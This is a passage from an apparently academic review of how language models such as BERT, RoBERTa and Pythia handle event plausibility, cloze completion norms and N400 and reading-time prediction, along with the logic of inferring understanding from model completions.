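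The formula for the score shows why this can happen. Let $A$ be "The nanny tutored the boy" and $B$ be "The boy tutored the nanny". If each word is one token, the difference between the scores is

$$\text{PLL}(A) - \text{PLL}(B) = \Delta_{\text{nanny}} + \Delta_{\text{tutored}} + \Delta_{\text{boy}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the log-probability of that word in $A$ minus its log-probability in $B$, and the last term covers "the" and the punctuation. A test that hides only the verb measures $\Delta_{\text{tutored}}$. If the model finds "tutored" reasonable between any two people, this difference may be close to zero. The model could still prefer "nanny" as the one who tutors, and "boy" as the one who is taught, and those preferences would appear in the other terms.

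Predicting only the last word has a different weakness. It compares the probability of "boy" in $A$ with that of "nanny" in $B$, so a general preference for the more common word can decide the result. In the whole-sentence comparison, each word appears once in each sentence, so much of the effect of its general frequency cancels out. With a single blank, the model also divides probability among synonyms. After "The teacher bought the", it may give some probability to "computer", leaving less for "laptop", although the two sentences describe much the same event.

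A wrong preference at one blank is therefore weak evidence that a masked model lacks event knowledge. This applies to ROLE-88, which hides only the verb, although a model's success there is still evidence of such knowledge. It also applies to a study by Pedinotti and colleagues (2021) on the typical participants in events, which compared predictions at a single masked position. Kauf and colleagues warn that this method can underestimate what models know, but they still cite the study as evidence that models fail to learn general patterns of commonsense events. That conclusion fits their own finding that scores vary widely between synonymous sentences.

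Like other preference tests, a comparison of whole sentences doesn't show what a model would produce. BERT could correctly prefer the sentence in which the nanny tutors the boy and still complete "The nanny ___ the boy" with a verb that few people would choose.

### A guest, some medication and a cure

In most of these comparisons, the good sentence describes a typical event, so a model could succeed by recognizing what is typical, without distinguishing impossible events from unusual ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated these abilities in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, using sentences from experiments on human readers.

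One of the sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" is a typical ending, while "patient" and "guest" are possible but unusual. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything. "Patient" and "medication" are more closely related to the rest of the sentence than "guest" and "stamp" are.

The researchers report scores for 40 models, all left-to-right. Each English comparison uses 154 pairs. The table gives preference accuracies for three of the models, and each example ending represents all sentences of its kind.

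| Possible ending against impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | BLOOM 560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" against "stamp" | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 |
| "Doctor" against "medication" | .98 | .94 | .89 |
| "Patient" against "stamp" | .97 | .97 | .94 |
| "Patient" against "medication" | .79 | .73 | .78 |
| "Guest" against "stamp" | .79 | .75 | .85 |
| "Guest" against "medication" | .31 | .17 | .41 |

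In the last row, all three models score the impossible sentence as more probable more often than not. The other 37 models do too, and accuracies across all 40 range from .17 to .43. In Mandarin, the researchers tested 25 of the models on 57 pairs, and none scored above .50 on the corresponding comparison.

The models usually score the sentence with "guest" higher than the one with "stamp", so impossibility has some effect. But replacing "stamp" with "medication" reverses the order, although "medication" is also impossible. Its relation to cures and diseases evidently outweighs the fact that medication can't make discoveries. Michaelov and colleagues confirmed the effect of relatedness in an analysis that also accounted for typicality and word frequency. Sentences with more frequent words scored higher too.

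Larger models were not better at the hardest comparison. In Pythia, a family of models available in different sizes and at different stages of training, the 12-billion-parameter model scored .29 at the end of training, about the same as the 14-million-parameter model (.30). The larger model did much better on the comparison between "doctor" and "patient" (.77 against .55). More training and more parameters helped the models recognize typical events, but a related word could still mislead them.

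These results are closer to a single-blank test than they appear. The two sentences in a pair are identical up to the last word, and a left-to-right model gives everything before it the same score, so only the last word and the period can make their scores differ. But in Kauf and colleagues' test of masked models, every word could contribute, so we can't tell from the Sherlock Holmes study how BERT's whole-sentence scores would compare. They might be better, because they include more information about the event, or worse, because "medication" would also make "cure" and "disease" easier to predict.

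An earlier study by Jones and colleagues (2022), summarized by Michaelov and colleagues, provides some direct evidence about masked models. In one item, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are an unusual choice but would work, while water would not. BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently give the unusual but possible endings a higher probability than the impossible ones, but GPT-3 did so on average. The original experimenters had balanced how closely the two kinds of endings were related to the story, so a misleading association is less likely to explain the results. The results are averages and don't show how many items each model got right.

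### Looking for plausibility inside the network

A model's internal states could distinguish possible from impossible events even if its word probabilities don't. To test this in BERT, RoBERTa and the left-to-right models, Kauf and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences as plausible or implausible from the numbers a layer computes for them. As a realistic upper limit, they trained the same kind of classifier on average human ratings.

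The table gives average accuracies for the last third of each network's layers, calculated from the published differences from this limit. The researchers found no reliable difference from the limit for either model in the first row.

| Training sentences → test sentences | Human ratings | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible events → impossible events | .98 | near the limit | near the limit |
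| Unlikely events → unlikely events | .84 | .72 | .77 |
| Impossible events → unlikely events | .73 | .56 | .60 |
| Active sentences → passive sentences | .91 | .66 | .69 |

The networks therefore contain information about both kinds of events, but it is clearer for the impossible ones. A probe that has learned to recognize impossible events does poorly on unlikely ones, which supports the idea that it detects violations of what a verb requires. The drop from active to passive sentences also shows that part of what the probe learns depends on sentence form. A probe trained on both forms did about as well on the mixture as the separate probes did on their own kind of sentence.

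In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in GPT-2 and much newer left-to-right models, but tested no masked models. They divided events more finely. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable. They class "The laptop bought the teacher" as inconceivable rather than impossible because it breaks a selectional restriction, so their "impossible" events differ in kind from those in the earlier study.

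To find a direction in the network that separates two categories, they took pairs of sentences that differ in category and subtracted one internal state from the other. They then averaged the differences:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the states that a chosen layer computes at the final period of the two sentences in pair $i$. For a new pair, they checked which sentence's state lay farther in the direction $\bar{v}$, as measured by its product with $\bar{v}$. They found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on three other sets, including the pairs on which the models had failed in the Sherlock Holmes study.

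In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probabilities did. They also worked on the misleading pairs, such as research funded by a traveler or by a microscope, where the wrong sentence systematically got the higher probability. Results for smaller models were mixed, and their sentence probabilities separated probable from inconceivable events better than the directions did.

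The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Michaelov and colleagues measured the probabilities that a model uses to predict text, which also reflect relatedness and word frequency. Lepori and colleagues found a way to extract plausibility from the same kinds of networks with less influence from either. However, their method uses labeled examples to choose both the direction and the layer, so, as with a probe, success doesn't show that the network normally relies on this information.

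They also compared the directions with people's judgments of whether an event could happen. The table shows predictions based on Gemma 2 9B's internal states and on its sentence probabilities.

| Someone is about to ... | People who say "possible" | From internal states | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
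| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

For three of these four events, the predictions from internal states are much closer to people's judgments than those from sentence probability. For the fourth, staying awake for five days, the prediction from sentence probability is slightly closer, but that method gives nearly the same answer for all four events. A separate classifier, trained on human answers, converted both kinds of scores into these percentages, so the model did not produce them on its own.

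To test whether the directions affect behavior, Lepori and colleagues added them to a model's internal states while it generated text. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with answers such as "tape measure" and "ruler". With the direction for impossible events added, it produced "telescope" and "microscope". The unmodified model also assigned lower probability to the altered text, and the lowest when the direction was for inconceivable events. This is preliminary evidence that the directions matter for prediction. But any change that damaged the model's writing could also make the text less probable, and some completions, such as "laser", were still quite reasonable.

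### Asking models to judge shades of plausibility

Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, asked newer models, none of them masked, to write and judge event sentences instead of measuring word probabilities. For each verb, a model had to write four sentences that differ only in who acts. In one set, somebody catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible, and a ballerina clearly implausible. All four events are possible, so the task concerns degrees of likelihood.

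GPT-5.1 produced a good set for 16.7% of 60 verbs without written reasoning or revision, 28.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 75.0% when it could also revise its sentences after criticism. These percentages don't measure event knowledge alone, because a good set also needed four people whom a viewer could tell apart in a picture. GPT-5.1 judged the sets, including its own, and a second model, Qwen3-30B, agreed with 81.5% of its decisions about which were good.

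The researchers also compared the judgments of six models with those of eight psycholinguistics students, who rated 120 of the sentences. The somewhat implausible sentences were the hardest. The best model put only 57% of them in the intended category, where guessing among the four categories would give 25%. The students disagreed most about sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so some of the models' errors may reflect uncertain labels. For instance, it is not obvious that a hockey player on a soccer field is less likely to catch the ball than a referee.

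## Model completions compared with human completion norms

When about 100 people completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm" and 9% "bee". A test that accepts only "hive" would mark more than half of their answers wrong. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the probability a model gives each word with the share of people who chose it. A model that answers like people should give higher probabilities to words that more people chose.

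### The Peelle norms

Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, collected the answers to the bee sentence. They wrote sentences of eight to ten words, some with an ending that seemed easy to predict and some without, and removed the last word of each. Then they asked people online to type the first word that came to mind, "not the most interesting response". The published norms contain at least 100 answers to each of the 3,085 sentences, from 303 native speakers of English aged 21 to 72.

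People agree on some sentences much more than on others. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something ___", 94% wrote "sour". Peelle and colleagues measure the disagreement by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i) \log_2 p(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the share of people who gave answer $x_i$. The entropy is zero if everyone gives the same word and grows as the answers spread out. It is 0.48 bits for the baby and 2.66 bits for the bees, which is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely words.

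The norms also depend on some judgment calls. The researchers corrected about 1% of the answers by hand, such as changing "deet" to "deer" in a sentence about a hunter. They counted "behive" as "beehive" but kept "beehive" separate from "hive". Merging "beehive" and "hive" would raise the top answer's share from .43 to .47.

A word's cloze probability can also change with what people have just read. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, used sentences from these norms that few people had completed with a particular word. Their own participants gave that word 11.2% of the time, but 28.4% after reading it once in a different sentence. Peelle and colleagues' participants completed more than 1,000 sentences each on average, so some of their answers may have carried over from earlier sentences, which can't happen with a model that receives one sentence at a time.

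### What 100 answers can miss

A model gives every entry in its vocabulary some probability, but a reasonable word has a cloze probability of zero if nobody in the sample happened to write it. If a share $p$ of all people would choose a word, the chance that none of $n$ respondents gives it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of people would choose a word, the probability that none of 100 respondents gives it is $.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of respondents.

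| Share of people who would choose the word | 30 respondents | 40 respondents | 100 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 74% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

Norms overestimate the probability of the rare words that do appear in them. A word that 0.2% of people would choose has an 18% chance of appearing among 100 answers. If it does, its cloze probability is at least .01, five times too high. A model that gives the word a probability of .002 is therefore right, although it doesn't match the norms.

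But small samples can't explain large differences. A standard estimate of the chance that the next person would give a new word is the share of answers that only one person gave. In the bee sentence, only "disease" and "yellowjacket" were given once, and together they make up about 2% of the answers. If a model puts half of its probability on words that nobody wrote, sample size can't explain most of that half.

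Even with unlimited respondents, a word's cloze probability could differ from the probability people assign to it. Suppose everyone thinks that "tea" has a 60% chance of coming next and "coffee" 40%. If they all write the likelier word, "tea" gets a cloze probability of 1. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) point out in *Large-scale cloze evaluation* that researchers usually assume instead that each person draws an answer at random from the same set of probabilities. Nobody can check this directly, because a single answer doesn't show what else the person considered.

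### Too little probability for people's answers

Jacobs and colleagues compared the Peelle norms with the predictions of RoBERTa-base and several left-to-right models. These are the top five answers to the bee sentence.

| Rank | People | RoBERTa-base | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive | swarm | bee | swarm |
| 2 | swarm | bee | swarm | bee |
| 3 | bee | hive | hive | new |
| 4 | nest | sting | black | pest |
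| 5 | wasp | spider | bad | h |

RoBERTa's top three words are the same as people's, in a different order. "Sting" is also a human answer, given by 4% of people. "Spider" is not among the published answers, and it makes less sense, since hating bees is no reason to fear a spider. Some of the left-to-right models' words probably begin something longer. "Black" and "bad" could start a phrase, and "h" is presumably the first piece of "hive". People saw that only one word was missing, but a left-to-right model doesn't have that information, so it assigns some probability to words that can't end the sentence.

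All the models usually gave people's answers too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Jacobs and colleagues scored only the first piece of each word, which is always at least as probable as the whole word, so the shortfall for whole words is at least as large as the one they measured.

RoBERTa appears only in this part of the study, but the ranking results come from the left-to-right model Pythia-160M. Pythia ranked people's most common answer first in 28% of cases. In the German norms of Sterner and colleagues, a person picked at random would give the most common answer 46% of the time, though the comparison is rough because those norms use different sentences. Pythia's top 40 predictions generally included no more than 10 of the human answers, while the Peelle norms contain about 17 different answers per sentence.

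Jacobs and colleagues also report that the model ranks people's rare answers too high and their common answers too low. Some of this follows from the weak agreement between the two rankings. If two lists of the same words agree only partly, the words at the top of one will on average be lower in the other, and those at the bottom will be higher. People would likewise rank the model's top answers too low. The finding therefore adds little to the low correlation and doesn't by itself show that the model is biased toward rare words.

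In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) found that probabilities from RoBERTa-base, a masked model, correlated less well with the Peelle norms than those from two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Pythia-160M had the highest rank correlation, at .452. All three models agreed less with people on rarer answers.

The three models also differ in their training text and in other parts of their design, so their results don't show that masked training makes a model less like people. To test RoBERTa, the researchers added a mask token to the end of an unfinished sentence, which is not quite how it was trained. BERT did very badly on Ettinger's passages when the blank had no period after it, but RoBERTa's sensible answers to the bee sentence suggest that it does better without one.

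Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also warn against treating a higher correlation as evidence that a model works more like a person. They applied each model's output step to its earlier layers to see how the predictions develop. The probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, but changed sharply at the end in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. RoBERTa's top predictions in the middle layers were often rare strings of characters or punctuation marks. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia still correlated at .92, so models can produce very similar probabilities in different ways.

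### Larger models come somewhat closer

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the same norms with Pythia models of seven sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models ranked people's answers more as people did, but each increase in size helped less. Removing repeated documents from the training text also improved the fit, while the longest training slightly reduced it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without repeated documents fit best. Its probabilities correlated with people's at .49, and its rankings at about the same level.

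That model still gave many human answers too little probability. Words that 75% of people chose received about .25 on average. The averages were much closer to the human proportions for words that everybody or almost nobody chose. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models are often wrong by orders of magnitude, because an average can be nearly right when most of the individual probabilities are far off. If eleven words each have a cloze probability of .01, and the model gives ten of them .0001 and the other .1, its average is about .009, although ten of the eleven are a hundred times too low.

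A model might give human answers too little probability only because it has to spread some over the rest of its vocabulary. Jacobs and Grobol tested this by dividing each probability by the total for the answers that people gave:

$$p'(w \mid c) = \frac{p(w \mid c)}{\sum_{v \in R_c} p(v \mid c)}$$

Here $R_c$ is the set of human answers to context $c$. The model's adjusted values add up to 1 for each sentence, as the human values do, so they can't all be too low. Most were still too low, and those for the words that nearly everyone chose were perhaps slightly too high. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary therefore doesn't remove the disagreement between the model and people.

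Larger models may do better partly because they depend less on short word sequences. The researchers built a program that predicts a word from how often sequences of up to five tokens appear in Wikipedia. Its scores had a rank correlation of .57 with the 70-million-parameter model's probabilities and .44 with the 2.8-billion-parameter model's. People's answers were much more weakly related to these counts (.18).

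A model could also choose different words from people but use them in similar contexts. To test for this, Jacobs and Grobol represented each word by the sentences in which people gave it, and again by the sentences in which a model gave it. Then they compared the word's nearest neighbors in the two sets:

$$\text{overlap}(w) = \frac{|N_{\text{people}}(w) \cap N_{\text{model}}(w)|}{|N_{\text{people}}(w) \cup N_{\text{model}}(w)|}$$

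For "bee", the five nearest words in people's answers are "moth", "mosquito", "spider", "bug" and "bird". The largest model has "insect" instead of "bird", so the two lists share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 67%. With 20 neighbors per word, the average overlap was only slightly higher for the largest model (49.8%) than for the 70-million-parameter model (48.7%), although the largest is 40 times the size.

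Neither of these studies reports how well one group of people would predict another on the same measure, so it is hard to judge how poor a correlation of .49 is. Sterner and colleagues found that the cloze probability of the most common answer correlated at .95 between people who read the sentences and people who heard them. But that figure leaves out the rare answers, on which two groups of people would agree least. Comparing two halves of the Peelle respondents would be fairer. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, so the results don't show how well today's models would do.

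*Cloze Distillation* (Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy, 2020) dealt with the sampling problem by treating each model like a group of respondents. In the Provo Corpus, the source of the human data, about 40 people guessed each next word of 55 short texts. The researchers drew 40 random answers from each model for every context, in proportion to the model's probabilities. They measured the difference from people's answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Better language models were again closer to people, with an average divergence of 2.30 for GPT-2, 3.74 for a small neural network and 3.89 for a program that counts five-word sequences.

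Even when people miss the author's word, their answers usually have a lot in common with it. One Provo text mentions closed schools, buried cars and "streets still blocked". Only 7% of people guessed "blocked", but 79% gave a verb and 72% gave a word ending in "-ed", most often "closed" or "covered". Comparing only exact words leaves out this partial agreement.

### People's answers differ from ordinary text

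A model trained on text learns which words writers use, and these are not always the words people give in a cloze task. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, asked 134 students to continue 300 four-word sentence beginnings. They also counted how each beginning continued in a trillion words of web text and in a large collection of books. The correlation with people's answers was .52 for the web text and .59 for the books.

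| Beginning | Next word | Share in web text | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
| After a cup of | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| In the winter and | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| It usually takes the | cake | not found | 8.3% |

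People's answers were more evenly spread than the words in the texts. Smith and Levy modeled this by raising the text probability to a power:

$$P_{\text{cloze}}(w \mid c) \propto P_{\text{text}}(w \mid c)^{\alpha} \times (\text{effects of the word itself})$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and no other effects, word frequencies in people's answers would match those in the texts exactly. The estimate was .79, so a word 100 times as frequent as another in the texts would be only about 38 times as frequent in people's answers.

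People also favored familiar words and words associated with others in the sentence. Writers usually write "fall and winter", so "fall" seldom follows "winter and". But "winter" makes people think of "fall", and nearly a fifth of them completed the phrase with it.

These preferences could come from the artificial task, which gives people time to reflect on their answers. To test this, Smith and Levy measured how long 38 other students took to read some of the same continuations. Cloze probability helped to predict reading times even after accounting for the word's frequency in the texts, but frequency did not help after accounting for cloze probability. At least some of the preferences therefore seem to affect people's expectations during ordinary reading. The evidence was weaker for the book counts, where the effect of cloze probability was no longer significant after the researchers controlled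 for properties such as familiarity.

This changes what the correlation of .49 means for language models. Counts from real text agreed only moderately with people's answers, so a model that predicted text perfectly could still be a mediocre match for the norms. A poor match therefore doesn't show that a model has learned its training task badly or knows too little about bees. The figures come from different sentences and use different kinds of correlation, so we can't treat .52 or .59 as an exact upper limit.

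If the training text is partly responsible, training on people's answers should help. Eisape and colleagues trained their small neural network to predict both the next word of a text and the distribution of human answers. They report that what it learned carried over to answers for paragraphs left out of training.

### Predicting the N400

Models can predict people's immediate brain response to a word better than cloze probability does. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) used N400 recordings from 334 people in nine laboratories. After removing nouns that nobody had given in the cloze task and words missing from at least one model's vocabulary, they had 15,551 responses to 94 sentences. They gave every model, including the masked ones, only the words before the noun, because that was all the participants had read when they reached it.

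The researchers converted each probability into surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w \mid c)$, which, like BERT's training penalty, is larger for less expected words. They then compared how well surprisal from each model and from the cloze answers predicted the N400. A negative number in the table means that the model predicted the N400 better than cloze did. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 4 or more is considerable.

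| Model | Average probability of the noun | Difference from cloze | Adds to cloze? | Does cloze add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | .53 | −11.4 | yes | no |
| RoBERTa-large | .50 | −8.4 | yes | no |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | .30 | −6.5 | yes | no |
| BERT-large | .32 | −1.3 | yes | yes |
| GPT-2 XL | .38 | worse by more than 4 | no | yes |

People's cloze answers did not detectably improve predictions of the N400 that already used surprisal from RoBERTa, ALBERT or GPT-3. With BERT, surprisal and the cloze answers each added information that the other lacked. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the brain process behind the N400 may be more sensitive to the statistics of language than researchers had thought.

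This success is compatible with the poor match to the Peelle norms, because the two comparisons ask different things of a model. ALBERT gave the nouns an average probability of .30, while the cloze average was .63. By the standard of matching people's answers, it was far too low. But a regression is free to rescale a predictor. Suppose a model's probability is always the square of the cloze probability, so that .5 becomes .25 and .1 becomes .01. Its surprisal is then exactly twice the cloze surprisal:

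$$-\log_2 p^2 = 2 \times (-\log_2 p)$$

The regression halves the weight and predicts the N400 equally well. Researchers can also change the shape of the curve. Michaelov and Bergen raised surprisal to the power 0.6 and found that, in 27 of 30 combinations of models and datasets, the result captured everything that surprisal and raw probability could explain.

The N400 analysis also uses only one word per sentence, a noun. A model could give that noun a suitable probability and spread the rest over words that no person would write, and the result would not change. A comparison with completion norms takes those other words into account.

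The N400 is also a quick response, whereas a person filling in a blank can consider several words and reject some. An experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe included sentences about Jack, who studied medicine and now works as a "doctor", "patient" or "tenant". Nobody offered "patient" or "tenant" as a completion, and people judged them equally implausible, but "patient" produced a smaller N400. Two neural networks, both weaker than the best models in the table, also gave "patient" a lower surprisal than "tenant".

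A tendency to favor related words can therefore help a model predict the N400 but lower its score on a test of event knowledge. The same tendency led left-to-right models to prefer "medication" to "guest" as the discoverer of a cure. It probably doesn't fully explain the results in the table, because the researchers excluded words with a cloze probability of zero, such as "patient". But a good fit to the N400 is not evidence that a model would reject the same words as a person who had time to think.

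The cloze probabilities in this study came from 30 people per sentence, so they could vary only in steps of about .03. Some of the models' advantage may come from their probabilities being finer-grained.

### Why models predict reading times better

Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, tested this explanation with reading times, another measure of how people respond to a word as they read it. They compared how well GPT-2 and cloze answers predicted six reading-time measures. GPT-2 did better on the four from eye tracking. Neither had a significant advantage on the other two, for which people pressed a button to reveal each word.

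The researchers then made GPT-2's probabilities cruder in three separate ways. They sampled only as many answers from GPT-2 as people had given, gave the same probability to all the words in a group with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", or restricted the model to frequent words. Each change significantly reduced how well GPT-2 predicted reading times. With only as many answers as people had given, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than cloze did.

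Much of the model's advantage in predicting reading times therefore comes from capturing differences too small to show up in answers from a few dozen people. The N400 advantage could have the same source, but this experiment didn't test that. Nair and Oh suggest collecting more answers and putting people under time pressure, since an ordinary cloze task has no time limit. They also caution that a model may fit reading times for reasons unrelated to human-like prediction.

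The models that best match people's cloze answers are not always the best at predicting reading times. In Eisape and colleagues' study, the small neural network matched cloze answers much less closely than GPT-2 did, yet its surprisal correlated more closely with the time people spent looking at a word (.47 against .40). This advantage disappeared when the analysis included word length and frequency. Jacobs and Grobol found that larger models match cloze answers better than smaller ones, but they cite other studies in which smaller models predict reading times better. They suggest that reading may depend more on short word sequences, and the cloze task more on meaning and distant context.

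Trott and colleagues note that surprisal also tends to underestimate how much structurally complex sentences slow readers down. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* (2024) similarly concludes that surprisal predicts brain responses to who does what to whom only when researchers add a separate preference for treating a noun as the doer of the action.

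## What a right or wrong completion can show about understanding

BERT-large ranks "car" highest when Pablo wants to borrow something to cut his lumber. Suppose it ranks "football" highest after the passage about the touchdown. These completions alone don't show that the model understands what happened on the field or that it fails to understand what Pablo is doing, because each conclusion depends on a premise that the completion can't establish.

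The inference from success to understanding runs as follows:

1. The model gives the expected word.
2. Only a system that uses who did what to whom, why, and what usually follows would give that word here.
3. Therefore, the model uses this information.

The inference from failure to a lack of understanding has the same form:

1. The model does not give the expected word.
2. A system that uses this information would give that word here.
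3. Therefore, the model does not use it.

Both arguments are valid, so whether they are sound depends on premise 2. In the argument from success, premise 2 is false if "touchdown" alone is enough for the model to predict "football". In the argument from failure, it is false if the missing period led BERT to predict punctuation, if another wording would have produced the word, or if the model predicted "mug" when the test counted only "cup" as correct.

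### How much one answer is worth

Premise 2 is rarely simply true or false, and Bayes' rule shows how much a partly true one is worth. Let $U$ mean that a model uses event information and $R$ that it gives the right word. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid R)}{P(\text{not } U \mid R)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(R \mid U)}{P(R \mid \text{not } U)}$$

Suppose a system that uses event information gives the expected word 74% of the time, as the average person does on the lipstick set, and a system that relies on association gives it 60% of the time when the passage contains a giveaway word and 10% of the time when it doesn't (the last two figures are invented). A right answer then multiplies the odds that the system uses event information rather than association by about 1.2 (.74/.60) if the passage contains a giveaway word and by 7.4 (.74/.10) if it doesn't.

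The same reasoning applies to misses. On ROLE-1500, two annotators gave GPT-3's verb in only 10% of the sentences they completed. If a system that understood the events also missed 90% of the time, a miss would lower the odds that a system understands them by at most a tenth, even if systems without that understanding always missed. Real models may use event information on some items and association on others, so the calculation is only a guide to which items are informative.

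Researchers can make premise 2 more plausible by ruling out other explanations:

| Result | Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Right | One word in the passage suggests the answer | Replace that word, and check that a program that ignores word order fails |
| Right | The model favors the same word whatever happens | Swap the roles or change the cause, and require both answers to be right |
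| Right | The training text contained the item | Write new passages |
| Wrong | The format calls for something other than a word | Change the format, for example by adding a period |
| Wrong | The wording is unusual or ambiguous | Try several wordings, chosen on other items |
| Wrong | Several words fit | Collect people's answers, and compare the expected word with clearly bad ones |

These controls only cover explanations that somebody has thought of. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which BERT had to choose the statement that fits an argument. In one example, the argument is that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be allowed to vote as an adult, and the model has to decide whether the argument assumes that car theft is a felony. After training on the task, BERT came close to human accuracy. The researchers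 who reported this also found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the answer. When they changed the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

A control that makes a wrong completion better evidence that a model lacks understanding can make a right completion weaker evidence that it understands. For example, comparing the expected word with only one bad alternative keeps a model from losing credit for a good synonym, but it also makes the item easier to pass by word association.

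### Competence and performance

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The paper illustrates the difference with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the subject well but fails because of nerves. It argues that researchers often check whether a language model has succeeded without the relevant competence, but seldom whether something else has made a competent model fail.

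A model might fail because the test also requires an unrelated skill, because another process in the network interferes, or because the model can't do enough computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the last problem with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its computation as often as the researcher chooses. In one test sentence, somebody wants to make lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, but needs larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model ranked "jars" above the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it ran few repetitions, but reversed that ranking when it ran more, although its parameters had not changed.

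BERT-large runs its 24 layers once for each prediction, so nobody can give it more time to fill a blank. It can't complete an inference that needs more steps than those layers allow while filling a single blank, even if its parameters contain every fact the inference requires.

Claims that a model has hidden competence need evidence too, because otherwise they could excuse any failure. The best evidence is a change to the test that removes the supposed obstacle and lets the model succeed. Adding a period let BERT succeed on the lipstick set, but making clear what "not" ruled out did not let BERT-base succeed.

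Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success just because its method differs from ours. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that has memorized a table of sums can't. By this standard, a model can know who serves whom without picturing a restaurant, but its method must work for pairs of people that rarely or never appeared in its training text.

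### Demands that hide ability

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether demands unrelated to the ability being tested hurt weaker models more, as they do young children. They compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 left-to-right models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For example, they measured the probability of a passage's last word directly, then again after a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the models choose between given answers with having them produce an answer.

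For tests scored as right or wrong, they calculated the "demand gap" from the accuracies on the less demanding test, $a_{\text{low}}$, and the more demanding one, $a_{\text{high}}$:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

The scale partly corrects for differences looking smaller when scores are near 100%. Accuracies of 80% and 60% give a gap of 0.98, and accuracies of 95% and 88% give nearly the same gap (0.95).

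Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size was statistically significant in three of the four tasks, though the gap hardly changed with size in most of the tests on Pythia models. Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

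Filling in a blank is about the least demanding test for BERT because it closely matches the training task, so failing it is better evidence of a missing ability than failing to answer a question. But all the models in this study were left-to-right and larger than BERT, so applying the result to BERT is an extrapolation.

Preference accuracy is also similar to choosing an answer, and top-1 accuracy to producing one. Hu and Frank point out that choosing between given answers requires less precise probabilities than producing the right one. BERT-large may therefore have some knowledge of roles despite its low top-1 accuracy on ROLE-88.

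### Ettinger: whichever cues predict best

Ettinger asks what information BERT can use when it assigns probabilities to words. She argues that people process language to work out meaning and judge truth, whereas predictive models "will simply leverage the most reliable cues". The word "not" often does little to help predict what comes next, so a model might never learn its effect from prediction.

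This argument doesn't rule out event knowledge, because the roles in a sentence can be the best available cue. After "which waitress the customer had", the roles make "served" a poor choice. But most text about waitresses and customers describes the waitress serving, so the nouns alone usually predict the verb well. On Ettinger's account, a model should therefore learn more from the nouns than from their roles. Lee and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the effects of replacing one noun and of swapping two.

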